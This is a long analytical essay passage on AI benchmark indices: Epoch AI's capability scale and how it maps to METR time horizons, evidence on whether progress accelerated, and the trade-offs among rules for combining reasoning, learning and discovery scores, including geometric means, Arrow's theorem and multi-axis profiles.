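Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, while the cybersecurity version adds many that the general index leaves out. All three use the general index's scale, so a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we'd expect of a model with a general score of 160. GPT-6 Astra's record of 170 for mathematics therefore compares it with other models, and can't show that it is better at mathematics than at another subject in any absolute sense.

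### How well one number predicts the scores

If a single capability number summarised a model, we could use it to predict the model's score on any benchmark. The paper's predictions have a typical error of about 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell a model that will struggle with a benchmark from one that will do well, but not to separate models with similar scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation between models.

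The prediction errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI found the same sort of specialisation in its component analysis and called it "Claudiness".

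Individual benchmarks mostly agree with the index. Epoch AI found that their rank correlations with it range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. But each benchmark helps determine the index, so it is partly being correlated with itself. Leaving benchmarks out is a more demanding check. In 100 runs that each dropped a random set of benchmarks, the paper's estimate of the rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year 95% of the time, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

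Companies may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. The paper estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that AI companies report in their own announcements and from benchmarks they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is two or three months of progress, and a gap that size could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, but a company can train for a benchmark without reporting its score, and the comparison may have been too weak to detect a modest effect.

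### From index points to hours of work

An index score of 150 gives a reader no idea of what a model can do. To make the numbers easier to interpret, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares them with METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. It fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known horizons and tested it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

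Capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models, and a close fit is much easier to get with so few.

GPT-5's capability is 1.05 units higher than GPT-4's, so the formula predicts that its horizon is e^(3.69 × 1.05), or about 48 times, as long. In METR's measurements, the ratio is about 61 on its current tasks and about 25 on its older ones, so 48 is a reasonable estimate. The table applies the formula to GPT-4, GPT-5 and two models released between them.

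| Model | Capability | Gain | Predicted horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 minutes | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The same progress looks like three roughly equal steps when we measure it in capability, but each step is much larger than the last when we measure it in minutes. Someone who has seen only a chart of the index may conclude that AI is improving steadily, while someone who has seen only METR's chart may conclude that progress is accelerating rapidly.

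METR's curve, 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k), has the same form as Epoch AI's formula, because it can be written as σ(k × (ln h − ln t)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of the horizon, h, takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the task's length, t, takes the place of difficulty. METR fits a slope, k, for each model, while Epoch AI fits one for each benchmark. METR reports the horizon itself, whereas Epoch AI reports a number that behaves like the logarithm of a horizon.

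When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. A 5-point error in the index would therefore double or halve the predicted horizon, and the leading models' intervals are wider than 5 points. The uncertainty is greatest for long-range forecasts. The paper extends its trend to October 2028 and predicts a horizon of 17 weeks, counting all 168 hours in each week, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

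The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers rise with a model's release date and would correlate well even if they measured rather different things. The conversion is much less reliable for models of similar ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both score 150, but METR measured a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5. The uncertainty in those measurements could explain the difference.

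### Are the steps really equal?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the index is an interval scale. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, needn't be linear in index points.

Treating the time horizon itself as the amount of capability instead would have strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's, so that one update would have added more capability than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. On the index, Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Opus 4.5, which is 24 points above GPT-4.

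METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very imprecise, but the problem arises with every doubling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and o3, released less than two months later, had one of two hours. Measured in hours, o3 added as much as all the progress before it.

Part of the explanation may be that the time a person needs tends to multiply as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might solve in an hour a problem that would take a bright beginner weeks of study, but we wouldn't call the student hundreds of times more intelligent. The index in effect takes logarithms, which brings the numbers closer to what we mean by ability. But a customer who pays for work by the hour may care more about the hours, so a doubling of the horizon could be worth about twice as much to them.

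The benchmark scores themselves can't settle which scale is right. Suppose we replace each capability C with K = e^C and each difficulty D with d = e^D. Epoch AI's formula becomes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + (d ÷ K)^α)

The predicted scores don't change, so K fits the data as well as C does. But equal steps in C become larger and larger steps in K, because each one multiplies K by the same factor. The choice of C is therefore arbitrary, as are the zero and the unit. The index has equal intervals only if we prefer C to K and to every other scale that keeps the models in the same order.

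On any one benchmark, a 10-point gain in C multiplies the odds (the score divided by the shortfall from 100%) by the same factor, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. This gives the points a precise meaning, but only in terms of answering benchmark questions. If you get 60% on a mathematics test and I get 40%, your odds are 2.25 times mine, but it doesn't follow that your mathematical ability exceeds mine by any particular amount.

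The intervals also depend on the shape of the curve. With the logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark is an improvement of 2 units, and going from 88% to 98% is an improvement of 1.9. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the second gain would be about a quarter of the first. The paper tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, which predicted the data about as well as the logistic curve. The choice probably makes little difference overall, because most models score in the middle of the range on some benchmarks, and the two shapes are similar there.

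A more serious weakness is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Real curves differ in other ways too. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If we let each benchmark have any rising curve, we could stretch or squeeze any part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to fit the same scores, so only the order of the models would be certain.

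People's impressions of the GPT models don't support Epoch AI's claim that equal gains on the index are equally impressive. The paper notes that many people found the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When it includes older models, though, it estimates the later jump at about 1 unit and the earlier one at about 0.6. It suggests that people had got used to the improvements through the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that data on the oldest models are sparse, either of which could explain the mismatch.

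### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Whether the scale's intervals are equal matters most for claims about acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Its September 2026 analysis puts the rate of improvement at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

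The method that found the April 2024 break often raises false alarms. When the paper applied it to simulated data in which progress never sped up, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the noisier or shorter simulations. The paper set the threshold for an alarm at a doubling of the rate of progress, which the real data narrowly missed. It recommends treating the method as a prompt for further investigation.

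Critics of the index have a more specific explanation, which is that the capability it measures may gradually have become closer to reasoning. Most of the paper's pre-2023 benchmarks test common sense, reading and general knowledge. Those from 2024 onwards include many tests of coding, mathematics and operating a computer, which are closer to what companies train reasoning models to do. Because saturated benchmarks have little weight, the newer ones largely determine the scores of recent models.

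Suppose that models' reasoning and knowledge both improve by 1 unit a year until 2024. Developers then concentrate on reasoning, and it improves by 1.5 units a year while knowledge improves by 0.5. An index that tests both equally keeps rising by 1 unit a year. An index whose newer benchmarks test only reasoning starts rising by 1.5 units a year, although the average of the two abilities is improving no faster than before.

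The slopes could add to the effect. A rise from 27% to 73% on a benchmark counts as 2 units of improvement if the slope is 1, but only 1 unit if the slope is 2. If the fit makes the slopes of newer benchmarks too shallow, it will exaggerate recent progress. Benchmarks released since 2024 have fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. Without the penalty on extreme values, they are about twice as steep, so the penalty may be making the fitted difference too small.

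METR's results aren't fully independent confirmation, because its task set also joins two kinds of task. The shortest tasks are single software actions that take people seconds, while most of the others require many steps in a row. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on individual steps could therefore look like a speed-up once the best models had mastered the short tasks and their horizons depended on the long ones. That shift happened at around the same time.

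Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the acceleration on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a new index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity, and checked how well each trend predicted the following six months. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

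The mathematics index is a useful answer to the critics because it covers one subject and uses the results on individual questions. The shift from knowledge towards reasoning can't explain an acceleration in this index, although the problem with slopes could still affect it.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that uses a single benchmark throughout, which makes its result harder to dismiss.

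I think progress in mathematics and coding probably sped up. Companies changed how they trained their models at about the same time, and computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which suits the new training. The size of the change is much less certain because it depends on the intervals. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. To find out, someone would need to run models from 2023 to 2026 on the same tests in other fields, with questions easy enough for GPT-4 and hard enough for Claude Opus 5.

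## By what rule should reasoning, learning efficiency and discovery be combined?

Epoch AI's method estimates how benchmarks relate to each other from the scores of models tested on several of them. It is of little use for discovery so far, because hardly any models have solved an open problem. Anyone who wants one number for reasoning, learning efficiency and discovery therefore has to choose a rule for combining them.

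Three hypothetical systems are enough to compare the main rules. Each system's reasoning score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, its learning efficiency score is a percentage of the human level, and its discovery score is the number of conjectures it solves from a list of 68.

| System | Reasoning | Learning efficiency | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 2 |
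| B | 70 | 60 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 5 |

### Three rules, three winners

An obvious first rule is to divide each score by the highest possible score, which is 100 for the first two columns and 68 for the third, and average the results. System A gets (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.03) ÷ 3, or 0.376. The table compares this rule with min-max rescaling, where the lowest score in each column becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and with a version of the first rule that gives reasoning most of the weight.

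| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the highest possible score, then average | 0.376 | 0.438 | 0.358 | B |
| Rescale from lowest to highest, then average | 0.417 | 0.444 | 0.500 | C |
| Divide by the highest possible score, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.543 | 0.455 | A |

Every system wins once. "Dividing by the maximum" is ambiguous, since it could mean dividing by the highest score that any of the three systems achieved (90, 60 and 5), in which case C wins with 0.78.

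B wins under the first rule because discovery barely affects the average. All three systems solved so few of the 68 conjectures that their discovery scores lie between 0.01 and 0.07. C solved four more than B, but this adds only 0.02 to C's average. Min-max scaling stretches the discovery scores to run from 0 to 1, so the same four solutions add 0.33.

Each rule implies an exchange rate between abilities. Solving one more conjecture is worth 1.5 points of learning efficiency under the first rule and 10 points under min-max. The rates differ almost sevenfold, even though both rules give the three abilities equal weights.

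I don't think either rate is clearly right. Nobody expects a system to solve all 68 conjectures soon, so measuring against 68 makes five solutions look trivial when they might be a remarkable achievement. Min-max avoids that problem, but its results depend on which systems are in the table. Suppose somebody adds a weak system D, which scores 60, 0 and 1 and is no better than A, B or C on anything. The learning column now starts at 0 instead of 20, which raises A's average from 0.417 to 0.528. B's stays at 0.444, so A moves from last place to second even though its own scores haven't changed.

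### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. The products are 3,600 for A, 4,200 for B and 12,000 for C, so the geometric means are about 15.3, 16.1 and 22.9, and C ranks first.

This rule avoids the argument about 68. Dividing the discovery column by 68, or by any other positive number, divides all three products by the same number. C's geometric mean is therefore 1.42 times B's whether we measure discovery in conjectures, percentages of the list or fractions.

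Moving a scale's zero, however, can change how the geometric mean ranks the systems. The min-max scores give each system a zero somewhere, so all three tie with a geometric mean of 0. A smaller shift can also matter. If the reasoning test consists of true-or-false questions, guessing alone earns 50%, and one could reasonably count only the marks above 50. That leaves A with 40, B with 20 and C with 10. C still ranks first, but A overtakes B. The geometric mean therefore needs a true zero on every test, which an Elo rating or a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have.

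A geometric mean still requires a choice of weights, which it applies as exponents. If reasoning has 70% of the weight and learning efficiency and discovery have 15% each, A ranks first.

Multiplying the scores also gives small counts more influence. If B had solved three conjectures instead of one, its product would be 12,600 and it would win. If it had solved none, its overall score would be zero, however well it did on the other measures. One or two solved conjectures are weak evidence of a difference in ability, so letting them decide the result is a serious drawback of multiplying.

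### From the average to the weakest score

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the generalised means, which differ in how far a strength can offset a weakness. For n scores, the formula is

generalised mean = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Suppose one system scores 90 and 10 on two tests, while another scores 50 on both. Both have an ordinary average of 50, but the first system's combined score falls to 30 under the geometric mean and to 10 if only the lowest score counts, while the second system's stays at 50.

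| p | Name | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 64 | 50 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 10 | 50 |

Values of p above 1 reward lopsided systems and values below 1 penalise them. When each score is divided by the highest possible score, system B leads A and C at p = 1 and stays ahead until p falls to about 0.4, when C overtakes it. At any p other than 0, changing the units of the scores can change the ranking.

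The right value of p depends on how people will use the system. A research assistant that forgets every experiment overnight might be nearly useless however good its mathematics is, so a low p suits that use. A company that can choose which tasks to hand over will give the system only those it does well, so the system's weaknesses may not matter and a higher p may be better.

### Fourati's coherence measure

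The AGI Score averages a model's marks in ten cognitive domains, so full marks in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every domain. In people, reasoning depends on working memory, and in engineering, the weakest component often limits the whole system.

Fourati calculates the generalised mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The calculation uses the earlier version of the AGI Score, on which GPT-5 scored 58%.

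| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati gets a geometric mean of 16% for the model by replacing zeros with a floor of one in a million, which he describes as a "minimal detectable competence", and the choice of floor largely determines the result.

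| Floor for a zero score | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One in a million (0.0001%) | 16% |
| One in a thousand (0.1%) | 31% |
| One in a hundred (1%) | 39% |

No memory test could distinguish a model that remembers one thing in a million from one that remembers nothing. Most couldn't distinguish a model that remembers one thing in a hundred either, so 39% is as defensible as 16%. With the 1% floor, the coherence measure itself rises from 24% to about 36%.

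The floor also leads to strange judgements about progress. Raising GPT-5's memory score from zero to 1% would add 23 percentage points to its geometric mean, while raising it from 1% to 30% would add only 16, although users would surely notice the second improvement much more.

The range of p and the split of long-term memory into two domains matter as much. When a model scores zero in a domain, nearly all its results for negative p are close to zero, so including them roughly halves its score. If Fourati had averaged only from p = 0 to p = 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 46%. Averaging GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval into one domain also removes the zero, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine domains is 55%.

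Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than 58% to its scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% for one version and 18% for another. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the same puzzles in July 2026. A model with full marks in nine domains and a zero for memory storage would get only about 38% on the coherence measure, so GPT-5.6 Sol could match its puzzle score only if its memory and nearly all of its other weaknesses had been fixed. The two numbers were probably close in 2025 by coincidence.

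The argument from interdependence is also weaker than it appears. If poor memory limits a model's reasoning, the model will already lose marks on reasoning tests that need memory. Penalising the total for poor memory as well may count the same weakness twice.

The method does better when no score is zero. Fourati also applies it to 17 benchmarks from a Google DeepMind report. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%). The order reverses because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Claude scored 36.2%. The floor doesn't affect this result, and that weakness would matter to someone choosing a model to operate a computer.

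### What a year of life was worth in Zimbabwe

In its 2010 report, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made the same switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, considers this arguably the report's most significant measurement change. Under the arithmetic mean, the components were perfect substitutes, so a country could make up for any loss of health with enough schooling. The index is still a geometric mean in UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025).

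In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much income each country would have to gain to make up for losing a year of life expectancy and keep its index unchanged. Economists call this amount the marginal rate of substitution.

| Country | Value of a year of life expectancy, in annual income per person |
|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 |
| Liberia | $5.51 |
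| The richest countries | About $9,000 |

If Zimbabwe's government had adopted a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents a person but shortened lives by a year, the country's score on the index would have risen. In the index, a year of life was worth more than 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high.

The cause is the same as with GPT-5's memory. In a geometric mean, the value of a small gain on a component is inversely proportional to the country's existing score on it. Zimbabwe's income score was very close to zero, so a few extra cents raised it by a large proportion, and the index gave extra years of life little value relative to income. Ravallion found that switching to the geometric mean lowered the value placed on longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

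One defender of the new index, Francisco Rodríguez, argued that these monetary values weren't relevant to it and that calculating them was a mistake. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that anyone who cares how far one component can substitute for another already cares about trade-offs. I think he is right. UNDP changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it is fair to ask what the new ones are.

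Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution was a flaw but objected to this particular fix. He preferred an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also limits substitution. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that, while Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. Someone who builds an index should therefore check both the trade-offs and the rankings, because a formula can do well on one and badly on the other.

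Ravallion's calculation can also be applied to systems A, B and C. Under the geometric mean, solving a second conjecture would double the product of B's scores, as would raising its learning efficiency by 60 points, from 60 to 120. For C, solving a sixth conjecture would be equivalent to raising learning efficiency by only 8 points. Few people would choose these trade-offs if they saw them written down.

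### Combining rankings instead of scores

Since the trouble comes from units and exchange rates, we could discard the scores and keep only how the systems rank on each test.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A | B | C |
| Learning efficiency | B | C | A |
| Discovery | C | A | B |

We can treat the tests as voters and compare the systems two at a time. A beats B on reasoning and discovery, so it wins by two tests to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so whichever system we rank first, another one beats it.

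This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Cycles are fairly uncommon with only three tests and three systems. If each test ranked the systems at random, a cycle would appear about one time in 18.

Majority voting also ignores how large the differences are. A beats B partly because it solved two conjectures instead of one, and that difference counts as much as B's lead of 60 to 20 in learning efficiency. If we treated two conjectures against one as a tie, A and B would draw, and B would be the only system that no other system beats.

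Another common method is to average each system's ranks. A, B and C each come first, second and third once, so they tie. Suppose B's maker releases a cheaper version, B Mini, which scores 65, 50 and 0, worse than B on every test.

| System | Reasoning rank | Learning rank | Discovery rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 |
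| B Mini | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |

B now leads outright because B Mini ranks between B and its rivals on two of the tests, which lowers the rivals' ranks. A's maker could then take the lead by releasing an A Mini slightly worse than A, which would lower B's rank on reasoning and discovery. The leaderboard would partly reward companies for releasing weak models.

### Arrow's theorem

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 implies that, with at least three systems and at least two tests, no rule for combining the tests' rankings can satisfy all five of the following conditions.

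| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Refuse to rank systems when the tests disagree |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking with no cycles | Majority voting |
| Pareto | If every test puts X above Y, so does the result | List the systems alphabetically |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how the tests order X and Y | Average rank |
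| Non-dictatorship | No single test always decides the result | Use the reasoning test alone |

The full proof is longer, but a short argument covers rules that treat all tests alike and all systems alike. Independence means that such a rule must handle every two-to-one split in the same way. The majority wins, the minority wins, or the two systems tie. In the example with A, B and C, letting the majority win gives a cycle, and letting the minority win gives the same cycle in reverse.

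The remaining option is to treat a two-to-one split as a tie. Suppose two tests rank the systems A, B, C and the third ranks them B, C, A. A ties with B and with C, because the tests split two to one on both pairs. B and C must then tie with each other, although all three tests rank B above C. This violates Pareto, so this option fails too.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. An average of test scores on a fixed scale can satisfy the theorem's independence condition, because the comparison between two systems does not depend on any other system's scores. But somebody has to decide how many points of reasoning equal one solved conjecture. A geometric mean avoids the choice of units, but it requires scales with true zeros, and somebody still has to set the weights.

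### How unstable are real benchmarks?

Arrow's theorem shows that combining rankings can cause problems, but not how often it does. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much adding weaker models can change the order of the top ones. They used eleven leaderboards, each combining several tests, that rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Ranking by win rate gives the same order as averaging ranks. They took the top 20% of models on each leaderboard, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change their order the most when added. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model could move by at least half of the available places.

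They also studied seven benchmarks that average scores. Adding models to these doesn't change how the existing ones rank, so they considered replacing some of each test's answer key with random answers instead. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models' scores on each test without changing their order. The overall rankings again changed substantially. Benchmarks whose tests disagreed more were also less stable (correlation 0.96).

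Both experiments are designed to find the worst case, so a leaderboard that grows normally should change less. I also question whether the second kind of change is irrelevant. Randomising nine-tenths of a test's answers cuts the gaps between models to a tenth, which has the same effect as cutting the test's weight by that much. The experiment therefore measures how much the choice of weights matters. This would explain the trade-off, because weights can't affect the order when all the tests rank the models the same way.

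Later work looked for conditions under which majority voting is safe. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used results from MMLU's 57 subjects and treated accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. It found a cycle in the majority vote for one subject, formal logic.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
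| Speed | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Shortness of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Cycles like this appeared among the models in 51 of the 57 subjects. Average ranks did little better, because adding a model could change the order of the others. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

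These searches show that cycles exist somewhere in most subjects, but a typical comparison of a few models is less likely to contain one. Gordienko and colleagues tested many selections of models and found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time when all three criteria measured accuracy. It did so 81% of the time when one criterion measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

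With an odd number of criteria, majority comparisons between models cannot form a cycle if the criteria's rankings are single-peaked. This means the models can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks them lower the further they are from its top-ranked model in either direction. For example, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 fit on such a line when tested on questions about human ageing. The newer GPT-4, at one end, is the most accurate; GPT-3.5, at the other, is the fastest; and the older GPT-4, in the middle, gives the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three criteria, so it is a natural compromise.

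Cycles also can't occur when any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models. They can't occur either, again with an odd number of criteria, when every group of three or more models can be split into two parts so that all the criteria rank every model in the first above every model in the second. Such a split is often possible when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest.

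Nobody knows whether reasoning, learning efficiency and discovery usually meet any of these conditions. They are probably more like accuracy and speed than like three versions of accuracy, so some cycles seem likely.

When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they recommend reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, majority voting produced a full ranking for 40 and a clear winner for another 21. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models. For A, B and C, the shortlist would include all three.

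### Dominance

Two systems can sometimes be ranked without weights or exchange rates. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the AGI Score because it scores higher in seven domains and the same in the other three. GPT-5 would therefore rank ahead in any ordinary weighted average with positive weights.

Ranking by dominance relies only on the assumption that higher scores are better, so it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. None of A, B and C dominates another. If test scores were unrelated, one system in a pair would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three tests, but only about once in 500 with ten. Real test scores tend to rise together, which makes dominance more common, especially between models released years apart.

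A trivial difference can also prevent one model from dominating another. On the 17 benchmarks that Fourati analysed, Gemini 3 Pro dominates its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also beats GPT-5.1 on 16 of them, often by a wide margin, but trails it by 76.2% to 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. That tenth of a point is well within the noise, yet it leaves the two models unranked. Treating tiny gaps as ties would fix this case, but somebody would have to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

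Agreeing on a range of weights can be enough to agree on a ranking. On both scalings in the first comparison of rules, A beats B whenever reasoning has at least twice the weight of learning efficiency, whatever weight discovery has. Two people can therefore agree that A is ahead of B even if one gives reasoning three times the weight of learning efficiency and the other gives it ten times.

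## Would a profile of abilities serve better than one number?

Agreeing on a range of weights settles some comparisons, but other results don't fit any single ranking. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in tests such as ARC-AGI-1, yet score close to chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Many AI models do well on GPQA but poorly on the puzzles.

Suppose a typical person scores 95% on the puzzles and 25% on the science questions, while a model scores 50% and 90%. In a weighted average, the person leads if the puzzles have more than about 59% of the weight, and the model leads if they have less.

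An index like Epoch AI's doesn't require anyone to choose those weights, but it can't reproduce the results, because it predicts that whoever has the higher capability will do better on both tests.

### Four axes instead of one

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version of Epoch AI's index with four abilities instead of one. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. The formula extends item response theory:

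expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(L₁A₁ + L₂A₂ + L₃A₃ + L₄A₄ − D)

Here g is the score from guessing and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The A's are the test-taker's four abilities, and the L's, called loadings, measure how much the benchmark depends on each one.

An example with two abilities shows how a profile solves the problem. Suppose the person has a puzzle ability of 3 and a science ability of −3, while the model has a puzzle ability of 0 and a science ability of 2. On a test of difficulty 0 that draws only on puzzle ability, with a loading of 1, the person scores 95% and the model 50%. On a similar science test with four options per question, the person scores 29% and the model 91%.

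The formula still lets a strength make up for a weakness within a benchmark. If a test draws equally on two abilities, someone with 3 on one and −3 on the other does as well as someone with 0 on both. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
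|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all puzzle tests | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question sets | Below people, but the leading models haven't taken these tests |

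The lab named the axes after looking at the benchmarks that define them, and the names can be misleading. On WMDP Chemistry, experts score 43% and the best model scores 81%. Every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on the science axis, but few people would claim that the models of 2023 were better scientists than a committee of experts. The lab attributes this to the tests rewarding memory for facts from a whole field more than doing research.

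Four axes predicted the scores left out of the fit much better than one axis. The advantage was about 30 times its margin of error. But the comparison included the puzzle tests that people find easy, which a single axis is bound to predict badly, so it can't show how much four axes would help someone comparing only AI models. In Zhu's data, which contained only models, three factors predicted slightly better than one.

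The data are also very sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the lab estimates four abilities from an average of about six scores per test-taker. At first, repeated runs found different sets of axes. After the lab added two assumptions, all the runs found the same axes. The first assumption is that experts are at least as good as less expert groups on every ability. The second is that a new model probably improves on the previous one in its family. This second assumption builds in some of the progress that an index is supposed to measure, although strong enough data can override it.

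Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six, but fitted the scores just as well. The best models have probably passed the average person on Fluid Intelligence in the other six runs, but not in these four. The four runs also put people much lower on Agentic Capabilities, so models would soon overtake every human group. The four-axis model can show people and AI with opposite strengths, but the data don't yet settle who is ahead on two of the axes.

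### Scoring abilities by what questions demand

The four-axis model gets its axes from the scores, so new models or tests could change them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the abilities first in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

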